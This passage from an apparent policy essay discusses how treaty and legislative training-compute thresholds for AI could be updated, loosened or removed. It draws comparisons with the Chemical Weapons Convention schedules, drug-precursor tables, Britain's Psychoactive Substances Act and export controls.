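A schedule that lowers the training limit every year can't be enforced indefinitely. Dividing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by three each year would bring it down to 10²² in about four years. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, and nobody would inspect a cluster that small under the draft. Lowering the limit further would make more training illegal without giving inspectors any way to find it.

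A sensible update clause could combine these methods. An automatic reduction would deal with ordinary progress, and a review every six months would correct the rate in either direction. The Director-General's 30-day power would cover sudden jumps, such as another invention as important as the transformer.

### How older lists have kept up

Two older treaties, on chemical weapons and illegal drugs, also depend on lists of precursors.

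The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997 with three schedules of toxic chemicals and their precursors. Its members first changed the schedules in November 2019, more than 22 years later, after someone tried to murder the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attacker used a Novichok nerve agent that wasn't on the schedules, even though a former Soviet chemist had described it in a 2008 memoir. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition in October 2018, and Russia made its own proposal. The members adopted both sets of changes 13 months after the first proposal, and they took effect in June 2020.

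All this happened under the Convention's easier route for technical changes, which Scher and colleagues suggest their own treaty could borrow. The delay did less harm than it might have because the Convention bans any toxic chemical or precursor unless the owner has it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that suits that purpose. The ban applies whether or not the schedules list the chemical, so using a Novichok as a weapon was illegal all along. The schedules determine what countries must declare and what inspectors routinely check.

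The 1988 United Nations drug convention lists precursors in two tables. Any member government or the International Narcotics Control Board can propose an addition. The Board assesses it, and the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs decides by a two-thirds majority. The change generally takes full effect 180 days after the UN notifies governments.

| Fentanyl precursors added | Vote | In force |
|---|---|---|
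| 2 | March 2017 | October 2017 |
| 3 | March 2022 | November 2022 |
| 2 | March 2024 | Late 2024 |

The first of these additions took five months to reach a vote and a year to take effect after the United States requested it in October 2016. Traffickers then switched to chemicals that weren't in the tables, and the Commission took five years to list the next group. China tried a broader approach in May 2019 and controlled the whole family of fentanyl drugs. Chinese suppliers then cut their exports of finished fentanyl and sold more precursors to Mexican gangs, who made the drug themselves.

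The Commission has since tried to anticipate substitution. In March 2024 it added 16 closely related precursors of amphetamine-type drugs to the tables in a single session. The Board keeps a separate watch list of chemicals that are not in the tables. The list has no legal force, but it helps honest companies recognise suspicious orders. An AI chip regulator could publish a similar list of products it is considering for control, at little cost.

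The comparison between drug precursors and AI works best for substitution. NVIDIA introduced new chips for China after each change in the rules, much as traffickers switched to new precursors, although NVIDIA acted openly and lawfully. AI regulators have an advantage because only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, while thousands make chemicals.

But a chemical list goes out of date only when somebody switches to another substance. A kilogram of a listed precursor makes roughly the same amount of a drug every year, whereas 10²⁴ FLOP of training produces more capability each year, even if every developer obeys the law. Changes to the chemical schedules took about 20 months from proposal to effect. If a training threshold took as long to change, the computation needed for a given capability would fall sixfold in that time at a g of 3 and a hundredfold at a g of 16. The chemical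 and drug bodies also acted after a poisoning or a series of seizures. People who expect ASI to be uncontrollable don't think governments can wait for equivalent evidence.

### Lists and catch-all clauses

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban is a catch-all clause, which covers anything that serves a forbidden purpose, whether or not it is listed. ControlAI's bill also has a catch-all clause. Its main offence is facilitating the development of ASI, and the activities that count "include, but are not limited to" work on the listed skills and accelerants, so a developer could go to prison for work that is not on the lists.

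Britain has already tried a catch-all clause against drugs. For years, ministers banned "legal highs" a few at a time, while sellers kept altering the chemicals to get around each ban. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 instead banned the supply of nearly anything that affects the mind, with exemptions for alcohol, caffeine, medicines and a few other products. A Home Office review in 2018 found that shops had largely stopped selling legal highs, though some of the trade had moved to street dealers. The courts also had to work out what the Act covered. Two prosecutions over laughing gas collapsed in 2017 because the gas might have counted as an exempt medicine, before the Court of Appeal ruled that suppliers couldn't rely on that exemption when they sold it for recreational use.

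The Act worked on shops because shopkeepers had a business to lose. Large AI companies are in the same position, so a catch-all clause would probably deter them too. Like any vague ban, it would also deter small companies from harmless work.

A government can reduce this problem by giving notice before it punishes anyone. American export officials did so in April 2025, when they told NVIDIA that the H20 now needed a licence. NVIDIA then knew it needed a licence, but its competitors had to guess whether the same reasoning applied to them. An AI law could let officials use a catch-all clause to issue such notices, and make it a crime only to ignore one. It could also require officials to publish a general rule within, say, six months. Companies would then have fair warning, and Parliament could vote on the rule.

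Even a clear new rule can be unfair if it takes effect too suddenly. A large training run takes months, and Scher and colleagues' draft doesn't settle what happens if the threshold falls below the run's planned size partway through. The draft gives countries 120 days to move their chip clusters into monitored facilities when the treaty begins, but sets no such period for later changes. If the Technical Body lowered the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, a laboratory with 12 H100s could be in breach the same day. A drafter could apply ordinary changes only to new training runs and give chip owners another 120 days, with exceptions for emergencies.

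### Whether controls only ever tighten

Critics of emergency powers worry that governments rarely give them up, and drug law supports this worry. In February 2018, the United States put all fentanyl-related drugs under temporary control for two years. Congress extended the measure repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025.

Some of the AI drafts make it easier to tighten controls than to loosen them. Under ControlAI's bill, the Home Secretary can start monitoring a cloud company by sending it a notice, but both Houses must vote before the company can come off the register. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Director-General can use the urgent power only when inaction poses a security risk, so it would be hard to use it to raise a limit. Officials also have personal reasons for caution, because they would take the blame for a disaster that followed a higher threshold, while hardly anyone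 would notice if the rules had stopped someone from training a useful medical model. Scher and colleagues mention overzealous restrictions as a reason for careful review.

Computing controls have tended to loosen over time, however. The United States repeatedly raised its export threshold for supercomputers in the 1990s and early 2000s, and it now licenses H200 sales to China. In Europe, Erben and colleagues recommended a higher threshold in a study for the European Commission's research centre. Companies that would profit from a looser rule will lobby for it. Once a treaty had ended frontier training, it might not face the same pressure, because fewer such companies would remain.

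A few provisions would help someone who wanted a control removed. The Home Secretary must explain in each six-monthly assessment why the precautions don't restrict more than the threats require. Under both Scher and colleagues' draft and Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It*, researchers can ask the body in charge to change a category of restricted research, so the logician in the earlier example could at least apply to have theorem-proving programs taken off the list.

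A sunset clause would go further by ending a restriction automatically unless it was renewed. This would suit a single precaution or category of research. Applying one to the whole treaty would be risky, because renewal would presumably need consensus, and either government could end every limit by refusing.

### The case for raising or removing limits

If years of testing showed that models near the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft were harmless, part of the limit's safety margin would be unnecessary. Slower algorithmic progress would be another reason to raise the limit, or at least to stop lowering it.

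Better inspection could justify looser rules even if the danger stayed the same. Scher and colleagues want chips kept in declared facilities because inspectors currently cannot reliably monitor them from a distance. They think secure monitoring devices on the chips might take two to five more years to develop, and adding them to existing chips might take another one or two years. After that, a hospital could perhaps keep a larger cluster in its own building.

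Removing the limits altogether is a much bigger step. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for it:

- Researchers who work on making AI follow human intentions have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on ASI.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- The world has a single, jointly monitored project that develops AI cautiously.

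Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Tens of thousands of people signed a public statement from late 2025 that asked for broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support before anyone lifts a ban on superintelligence.

These conditions are reasonable, but none of them includes a number, and the draft's article on duration sets no time limit on the treaty. The United States and China would have to agree that the world had met the conditions, so either could keep the ban in place for reasons unrelated to safety. Companies that wanted to resume training could fairly complain that they couldn't know what would satisfy both governments.

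Experts also probably could not agree that a method works on ASI without trying it on systems more capable than the treaty allows. Researchers could learn a good deal from existing models, many of which took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. To study stronger models, the joint project would probably have to raise its own limit in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and test each new model before going further. At a g of 3, a tenfold increase is equivalent to about two years of progress in methods at the old limit, so inspectors would have some idea of how large each step was, but they could not be sure that the next one was safe.

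Governments might also lift the limits because the treaty was failing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project will build ASI against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. If they abandoned the agreement, they would be removing the limits before anyone had met the conditions, and would have very little time to replace them.
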